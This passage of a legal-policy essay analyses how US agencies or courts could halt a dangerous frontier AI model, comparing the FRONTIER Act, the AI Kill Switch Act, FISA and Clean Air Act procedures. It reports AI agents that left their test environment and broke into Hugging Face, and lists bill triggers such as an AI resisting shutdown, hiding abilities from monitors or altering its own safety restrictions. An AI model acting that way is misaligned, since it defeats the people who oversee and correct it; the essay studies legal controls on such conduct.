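Rozenshtein quotes an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a few days before the June order. Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

His support carries some weight because the power would bind his own company. But it would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and a large developer can afford outside assessments more easily than a start-up can. His proposal leaves the choice of route fairly open, since an agency or a judge could rely on the same assessment, though none was public on June 12.

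The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, is more suspicious of the government. It supported Anthropic in court and called the Pentagon's actions unconstitutional retaliation. It also objected that the June order singled out Anthropic while the government left other models with similar hacking abilities to voluntary testing. EFF accepts that real dangers may eventually justify limited regulation, as long as the rules are "rational and evenhanded".

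An AI law could enforce some of that evenhandedness by requiring any halt order to name comparable models and explain why they can stay in use. This would have been useful in June, when the company and the government disagreed about whether weaker models could do the same things.

EFF's other argument is about free speech. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that computer code can count as speech. If courts extended that principle to AI models, it would restrict judges as well as agencies. The Supreme Court has long distrusted orders that stop speech in advance, and refused to allow one in the Pentagon Papers case. A developer facing an injunction could at least raise this argument in court before its model was shut down.

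Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes a similar argument about procedure in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. He wants a published threshold for shutting down a model, written reasons, a way to contest the decision, and independent checks. The Mine Act gives mine operators something close to all four, so an agency could meet his demands without going to a judge first.

### The case for agencies

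Supporters of the agency route can point out that voters choose the President, who appoints the people who run most agencies. If officials leave a dangerous model running, or ruin a company by mistake, voters can hold the President's party responsible, but they cannot remove a federal judge. The D.C. Circuit's majority made a similar point about military suppliers when it said that the President and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

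Thayer (2026) criticized Lin's judgment on related grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. But he agreed with her that officials cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security.

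These arguments are strongest when the government is the customer, because any customer can choose its suppliers. They are weaker when an agency wants to stop everyone else from using a model. Elections are also a poor check on a single halt, since people vote on many issues at once and may have to wait years to vote. Another drawback of political control is that it allowed the President to turn a contract dispute into a government-wide ban with one post.

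A second argument for agencies is that judges add little when they hear only one side. The judge in the DEBT Box case was careful but still froze the defendants' money based on false information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually hears only the government, turned down 11 of nearly 34,000 surveillance requests between 1979 and 2012. That figure probably understates the court's influence, because the government sometimes changes or withdraws a request after the court raises concerns. Still, it suggests that a judge's approval may become routine.

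Congress could answer much of this objection by requiring the judge to call the company before ruling, unless a warning would increase the danger.

The government can also influence which judge it gets. A company that sells its model nationwide can often be sued in many places, and in some small court divisions one judge hears nearly every new case. Government lawyers could file where the judge tends to agree with them, which would make the decision less neutral than it appeared.

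Companies also choose their courts, as Anthropic did by suing in its home city. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that President Biden appointed Lin, while Trump appointed the two judges who later formed the D.C. Circuit's majority. But party does not explain everything, since Henderson, who sided with Anthropic, was appointed by a Republican, George H. W. Bush. Congress could limit the choice of court by sending every request for an AI halt to a single one, as it did for challenges under the 2018 law, and having that court assign the judge at random.

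## What do the AI bills in Congress choose, and can the two routes be combined?

Two bills in the US House of Representatives follow the agency route. One would give emergency power over frontier AI to the Secretary of Commerce, and the other would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Members introduced both on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had already published a model bill with emergency powers in 2024.

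### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of order

Section 8 of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in California's SB 53, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must do one of several listed things, such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, escape its developer's control, or give help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available.

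"Imminent" is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the bill defines it as a "present or impending" risk. The risk has to exist now, but the disaster may be some way off. In the Friday case, a one-in-twenty chance of a deadly attack within a month could qualify if Commerce considered that chance material. The amount of harm might be a bigger obstacle, because an attack on one hospital could injure fewer than 50 people.

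The definition would also have affected the argument over Fable 5 in June. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same software flaws. The bill excludes risks from information that people can get from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a competitor's chatbot would not count. Anthropic could have replied that help from a competitor's chatbot is still "publicly available", and a court would have had to work out how the two parts of the definition fit together.

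The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the risk is too imminent for that, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing when serving the order. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the danger, the restrictions and the criteria for lifting them, which is much more than Anthropic received on June 12.

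While the provisional order is still in force, the Secretary can issue a final order, which requires a full written finding with facts and reasons. The finding needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published relevant testing methods. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement.

An order also covers new models that the developer trains largely on the halted model's answers. Otherwise, the developer could distill the halted model into a new one and release that instead.

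### Forty-five days without a judge

The table shows the bill's slowest timeline, with the dates that would have applied if Commerce had served Anthropic with a provisional order on June 12, 2026.

| Day | What happens | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect | June 12 |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing | June 22 |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide | July 22 |
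| 45 | The provisional order lapses | July 27 |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it | October 25 |

If a developer requests a hearing on the first day, the Secretary must decide by day 31. The provisional order lapses a week after the decision unless a final order replaces it first. If the Secretary misses the 30-day deadline, the provisional order still lapses on day 45, and the Secretary cannot issue a final order until deciding the request, so a delay past day 45 ends the halt.

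At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The bill makes no exception to this disclosure for classified material, which could be a problem if the evidence came from intelligence agencies. But the Secretary picks the hearing officer and makes the decision, whereas a mine operator gets a hearing before an independent commission.

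No court can review or pause a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the provisional order lapses first, no final order follows, and on a plain reading no court can ever review it. Commerce could have imposed and lifted the June controls, which lasted 18 days, under a provisional order without any judge considering whether they were justified. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit would probably have failed at the start, because the bar on review applies to customers as well as developers.

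The bill stops the Secretary from issuing one provisional order after another, as the SEC did with its ten-day trading suspensions. A second provisional order against the same activity requires materially different facts. Final orders have no such limit, so the Secretary can renew one every 90 days, as many times as necessary, by making a new finding each time.

The bar on court review has a narrow exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer could use it to argue that 45 days is too long to wait for a judge. The exception less clearly covers a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a developer for public criticism, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had probably done to Anthropic. A judge might hear that claim anyway, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a fired CIA employee,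 the Supreme Court held that Congress must be clear if it wants to block constitutional claims.

A temporary restraining order (TRO) protects the developer much better than an immediate agency order, because a judge approves it beforehand and it normally expires after 14 days. If a model earns $10 million a day, a mistaken halt costs the developer $140 million over 14 days and $450 million over 45 days.

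Even after a final order, the developer may wait a long time for a court ruling. It has to sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for ruling. The court can suspend the order only if it finds it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Judges normally suspend an order if the party challenging it will probably win, but this wording seems to require more.

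A developer that wants to get to court as soon as possible might do better not to request a hearing. The Secretary could then issue a final order once the ten-day request period ended, and the developer could sue. But the Secretary could also wait until day 45 to issue the order.

### Where the FRONTIER Act uses courts

If a developer disobeys an order, the Attorney General can sue in the same district court. The judge "shall issue" an injunction or restraining order once the government shows that somebody has violated the emergency order or is about to. The government does not have to prove irreparable harm.

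After *Starbucks*, Congress has to use clear words if it wants judges to apply an easier test than the usual four factors, and this wording is clear. It would also save time, because the government would need to show little more than that the developer had received the order and its model was still running. A judge could decide that in an hour or two, instead of the 24 hours assumed earlier for a disputed TRO, and could then hold the developer in contempt if it still refused to comply.

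A developer could also owe up to $10 million per violation for each day it disobeyed, and an executive who willfully directed a violation could go to prison for up to ten years, compared with a maximum of one year for a first offense under the Mine Act. The Attorney General would have to sue for the daily fines in federal court, so *Jarkesy* should not bar them.

A more serious objection is that a developer could face these penalties before any court had examined the order. The bill expressly forbids a developer to contest a final order's validity in an enforcement case, which is defensible because the developer can challenge the order in a separate lawsuit. But a developer cannot bring such a lawsuit against a provisional order, and the bar on court review seems to stop it from arguing in its defense that the order is invalid.

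The D.C. Circuit upheld Superfund penalties in *General Electric v. Jackson* because a judge would first decide whether EPA's order was proper. In *TVA v. Whitman*, the Eleventh Circuit objected to penalties that did not depend on such a decision. The Supreme Court similarly held in *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), which involved men prosecuted for returning to the country after deportation, that the government could not base a criminal conviction on an agency's order if the defendant never had a meaningful chance for a court to review it. Congress could meet this requirement by letting developers contest a provisional order when the government tries to punish them for violating it.

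### One power for the whole federal government

The bill makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law for this purpose, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue immediately.

This clause is partly aimed at improvised orders like the one in June, but whether it applies depends on the reason the government gives. Lutnick's letter relied on export rules about foreign military intelligence services, and a future Secretary could call a model a serious national security problem without calling it an imminent catastrophe. The clause covers actions based "in whole, or in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a court could look beyond the official explanation, but it would need evidence of the real reason.

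The clause probably also bars federal agencies from using the court route. A Justice Department lawsuit asking a judge to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophe would be an action by a federal department to restrict that model. Section 8 provides for such an action only if somebody has violated an order or is about to. If the Secretary of Commerce declined to act, other federal officials could not ask a judge instead.

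States would keep some of their power to sue. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the bill targets. But states could enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, so California's nuisance claim against OpenAI could probably continue.

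The sponsors also tried to get warnings to the Secretary sooner. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to their records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, six times the 12 hours that a well-prepared government might need to halt a model. The Secretary would have no duty to act on the referral.

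### The AI Kill Switch Act

The other US House bill, H.R. 9917, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

A covered incident can be any of these:

- an AI system resists a lawful instruction to shut down
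- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it escapes control, for example by pursuing an unintended goal or changing its own safety restrictions

Some of these involve no injury, so the government would not always have to wait for a disaster. But the bill is poorly suited to misuse by people. In the Friday case, the model follows its users' requests and has not resisted attempts to shut it down. The government could argue that a model that ignores its developer's safeguards to help attack a hospital is pursuing a goal the developer never intended. The government would probably have to show that somebody had used the model this way outside testing, because the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing",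 which would include the laboratory's own tests.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if no answer comes, the request fails. The company should therefore have a result within a week, but the agency can prevail simply by not answering. A company that received an order on Friday evening would have to finish its petition by Sunday evening, and its model would stay off throughout.

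The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill does not appear to require it to ask the Secretary first, so it could file immediately. The court could suspend the order during the review, whereas no court could suspend a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. But the D.C. Circuit has no deadline to rule. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, the court took 30 days to refuse a stay and 200 days to decide the case. An appeals court also normally works from the agency's file without hearing witnesses, and the bill does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons.

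| | TRO without notice | FRONTIER Act provisional order | Kill Switch Act order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Sworn facts showing immediate, irreparable harm | Preliminary determination of an imminent catastrophic risk | Determination that a covered incident has occurred |
| First answer to the company's objections | On two days' notice, or less | Within 30 days of its request | Within five days of its petition |
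| First chance for a court to review it | Before it takes effect | After a final order, if there is one | As soon as the company files |
| Expiry | 14 days, unless extended | 45 days at most | None |
| Daily penalty for disobeying | Set by the judge | Up to $10 million per violation | Up to $20 million |

The Kill Switch bill's biggest weakness is that its orders have no expiry date. The bill does not require the Secretary to lift an order once the danger has passed, and a company that missed the 60-day deadline might have no clear way to reopen the matter.

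Enforcement would also be harder than under the FRONTIER Act. The bill lets the Attorney General seek "appropriate relief" in court but does not mention irreparable harm, so after *Starbucks* a judge would probably apply the ordinary four-factor test. The Secretary would impose the fines after a hearing inside the department, so anyone fined could use *Jarkesy* to challenge them.

The Kill Switch bill is the more practical of the two bills in two respects. It would require companies to maintain working controls for suspending accounts and shutting a system down, so nobody would have to invent them during an emergency. It would also let the department subpoena evidence and require it to check compliance through inspections or data from the system.

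### Would either bill have covered the July break-in?

Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who wrote the Kill Switch bill, presented it as an answer to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", as Rozen reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began during structured testing, which the bill excludes, and because OpenAI had not released the model involved.

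The government would have a decent reply to the first point, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. It is hard to call what they did a test once they were running commands on another company's machines. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

The second point is harder to get around, because the bill covers a company only for technology that it offers to others and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. A research model used inside OpenAI meets neither condition. Read literally, the revenue test could also exclude a bestselling new model. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. A judge might count revenue from earlier versions, or the department could change the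 definition by rule. Congress could settle the question by basing the test on the company's total AI revenue.

The mismatch is understandable, because the sponsor's copy is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI announced the incident. Congress could correct it by covering internal use and by stating that a test no longer counts as a test once the AI system reaches someone else's computers.

The FRONTIER Act would have been a better fit, since it covers development and internal use and lists a model escaping its developer's control among the dangers. But the Secretary would still have needed to find a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. On July 11, an official could have argued that agents able to break into one widely used platform might break into many others. OpenAI would have answered that the agents were trying to do well on a test. In August, Representative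 Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was seeking new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, so he will have more influence over the agenda when they take control of the House in January.

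The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. Subramanyam had wanted the committee to debate and amend it that month. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast reports that the new version would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Until the text is released, nobody outside the drafting process can tell whether the 45-day calendar has changed. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January.

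### An agency order that lapses unless a court extends it

Congress can combine the two routes, as it did in Section 303 of the Clean Air Act, which EPA used to keep the Limetree refinery closed. An EPA order under that section lapses after 60 days unless the agency sues. If it sues, the order lasts another 14 days, or longer if a court extends it.

This arrangement makes the government go to court, whereas the FRONTIER Act makes the developer do so. The choice determines which side is hurt by delay. Under section 303, the halt ends if the government's lawyers are slow. The agency also has to prove the danger in court, instead of only defending its decision on judicial review.

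The problem with the design is how long an order can last without a judge's approval. A refinery that needs months of repairs may lose little during a 60-day order, but an AI company could lose most of its customers. A company losing $10 million a day would lose $740 million over 74 days without a judge's approval. Congress could copy the design with a much shorter period, such as ten days, though not one as short as the 24 hours it gave EPA in 1977.

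A shorter period would also discourage weak orders, because an official who knew a judge would examine the evidence within ten days would have good reason to check it before signing. But the agency could still impose a nine-day halt and let it lapse. If Congress wanted a court to review such halts, the law would need to keep the developer's right to sue afterwards.

### Acting first and persuading a judge within a week

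The rules for emergency wiretaps are stricter. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected spy inside the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize the wiretap before getting an order. The Attorney General must reasonably conclude that there is no time to get one and that the facts would justify it, and must have someone notify a judge of the court when authorizing the wiretap.

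The government must then apply to the court as soon as practicable, and within seven days at most. If the judge refuses, or a week passes without approval, the wiretap must stop. The government generally cannot use what it learned as evidence in court, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

The government needs a judge's approval by the deadline, whereas under section 303 it can gain time just by filing papers. The government therefore bears the risk of a slow court. If this rule applied to AI, the agency could halt a model on Friday night, but the developer could switch it back on unless a judge approved the halt by the following Friday.

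The government testers' work on Kimi K3 suggests that a week may be enough to gather useful evidence. But it could be too short for a danger like the one at OpenAI, where investigators had to piece together what hundreds of agents had done. Congress could allow one brief extension if the judge needed it or if the developer had withheld information.

FISA's history suggests that deadlines of this kind tend to get longer. Congress first gave the government 24 hours to apply, as it had given EPA a year earlier. It extended the period to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. Agencies can usually point to cases in which they needed more time, while the people who benefit from a short deadline may not know they were targets. AI companies would know, and they have lobbyists, so the pressure on Congress might be more balanced.

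An AI law should not copy FISA's secrecy. The surveillance court usually hears only the government because a target who knew about the wiretap would stop talking. A developer already knows that its model is off, so the judge can hear both sides, which would make routine approval less likely than in the surveillance court.

The sanction for a bad emergency decision would also have to differ from the one for an improper wiretap. A court can keep the wiretap evidence out of a trial, but it cannot restore a developer's lost week of sales. Congress could let the judge order the government to pay the developer's legal costs, as Judge Shelby did in the DEBT Box case, and perhaps part of its losses if officials had acted in bad faith.

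Congress would also need to say how closely the judge should examine the agency's findings. If the judge only asks whether the agency was reasonable, the judge's approval may not add much, because almost any worrying test result could be enough. If the judge has to be convinced that the model is dangerous, the government may lose cases where the model really is dangerous, because the science is uncertain. As a compromise, the judge could decide independently what the tests showed but give some weight to the government testers' view of what the results mean.

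### A judge on call

A duty judge could approve the order before it took effect. Judges already approve searches in advance, and the federal rules let them issue the warrants by phone or other electronic means. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that OSHA's workplace safety inspectors also need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. Judges usually grant these warrants without hearing the employer.

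This is still the court route, but with most of the delay removed. The earlier estimate for a TRO was 36 hours, including four for internal approval and 24 for the decision. Letting the agency apply directly, without waiting for the Justice Department, might cut approval to two hours. A standard application form, a technical adviser on call and a four-hour deadline could cut the duty judge's decision to four hours. The total would then be 14 hours, only two more than for a summary order. These figures are assumptions, but they show that involving a judge does not have to add a day.

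| Design | Hours until the model stops | Longest halt without a judge's approval | Cost of that halt at $10 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | 12 | No limit, if the Secretary keeps renewing the order | $450 million by day 45, when the developer may first be able to sue |
| Clean Air Act section 303 | 12 | 74 days | $740 million |
| FISA's emergency rule | 12 | 7 days | $70 million |
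| Duty judge | 14 | None | None |

A duty judge's order would also be a court order, so if the developer refused to comply, the judge could hold it in contempt without a second case. And the developer would have less reason to suspect that an official had acted out of spite.

But the judge has to understand the danger in four hours, and one side's account could be misleading, as it was in the DEBT Box case. Phoning the developer would reduce that risk and add perhaps an hour. The judge should also hear from the developer again within a few days, because an overnight approval may deserve little confidence the next day.

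The judge might also refuse a halt when the danger is real. On the agency route, an overcautious judge can only shorten a halt that has already begun, but a duty judge can prevent it altogether. Congress could let the agency appeal quickly, or set a lower standard of proof for a halt of a few days than for a longer order.

The arrangement needs a fallback in case no judge answers. The agency could then act alone, under a rule like FISA's, if it recorded its attempts to reach the judge. During an attack like the one on July 11, some officials would want to act without waiting for a judge. The law would have to define that exception narrowly, or agencies might treat every case as that urgent.

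### Remedies short of a shutdown

Each of these designs is easier to defend if the first order is narrow. Rasser argues for giving the government options between doing nothing and shutting AI down. The timetable in that proposal allows three days for a review and then 30 days to write a full decision, so the developer would have a reasoned decision by about day 33. That is a week earlier than the slowest hearing under the FRONTIER Act, but officials would still need a measure they could take in the first few hours.

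The bills contain most of the provisions needed for this. The Kill Switch Act requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should favor the Act's milder steps where they would work. The FRONTIER Act has no general proportionality requirement, but the Secretary must lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk.

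The FRONTIER Act also allows an order that depends on the developer's safeguards. In June, Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to offer Fable 5 only with a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique, instead of banning the model. The restriction would have ended when Anthropic installed a working classifier, without another letter from the Secretary. Someone would still have had to decide whether the classifier worked well enough, and the government rejected Anthropic's first repairs.

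Congress could require more approval for broader orders. An official might be able to suspend a few dozen accounts without anyone's approval, but need the written agreement of the government's testers to require a new safeguard, and a judge's approval to take a model away from everyone. Mistakes in the smallest orders would do little harm and be easy to reverse. But officials might start with too small an order and lose a day finding out that account suspensions do not help when the dangerous wording is already on a public forum. In the Friday case, they would probably have to go straight to the judge.
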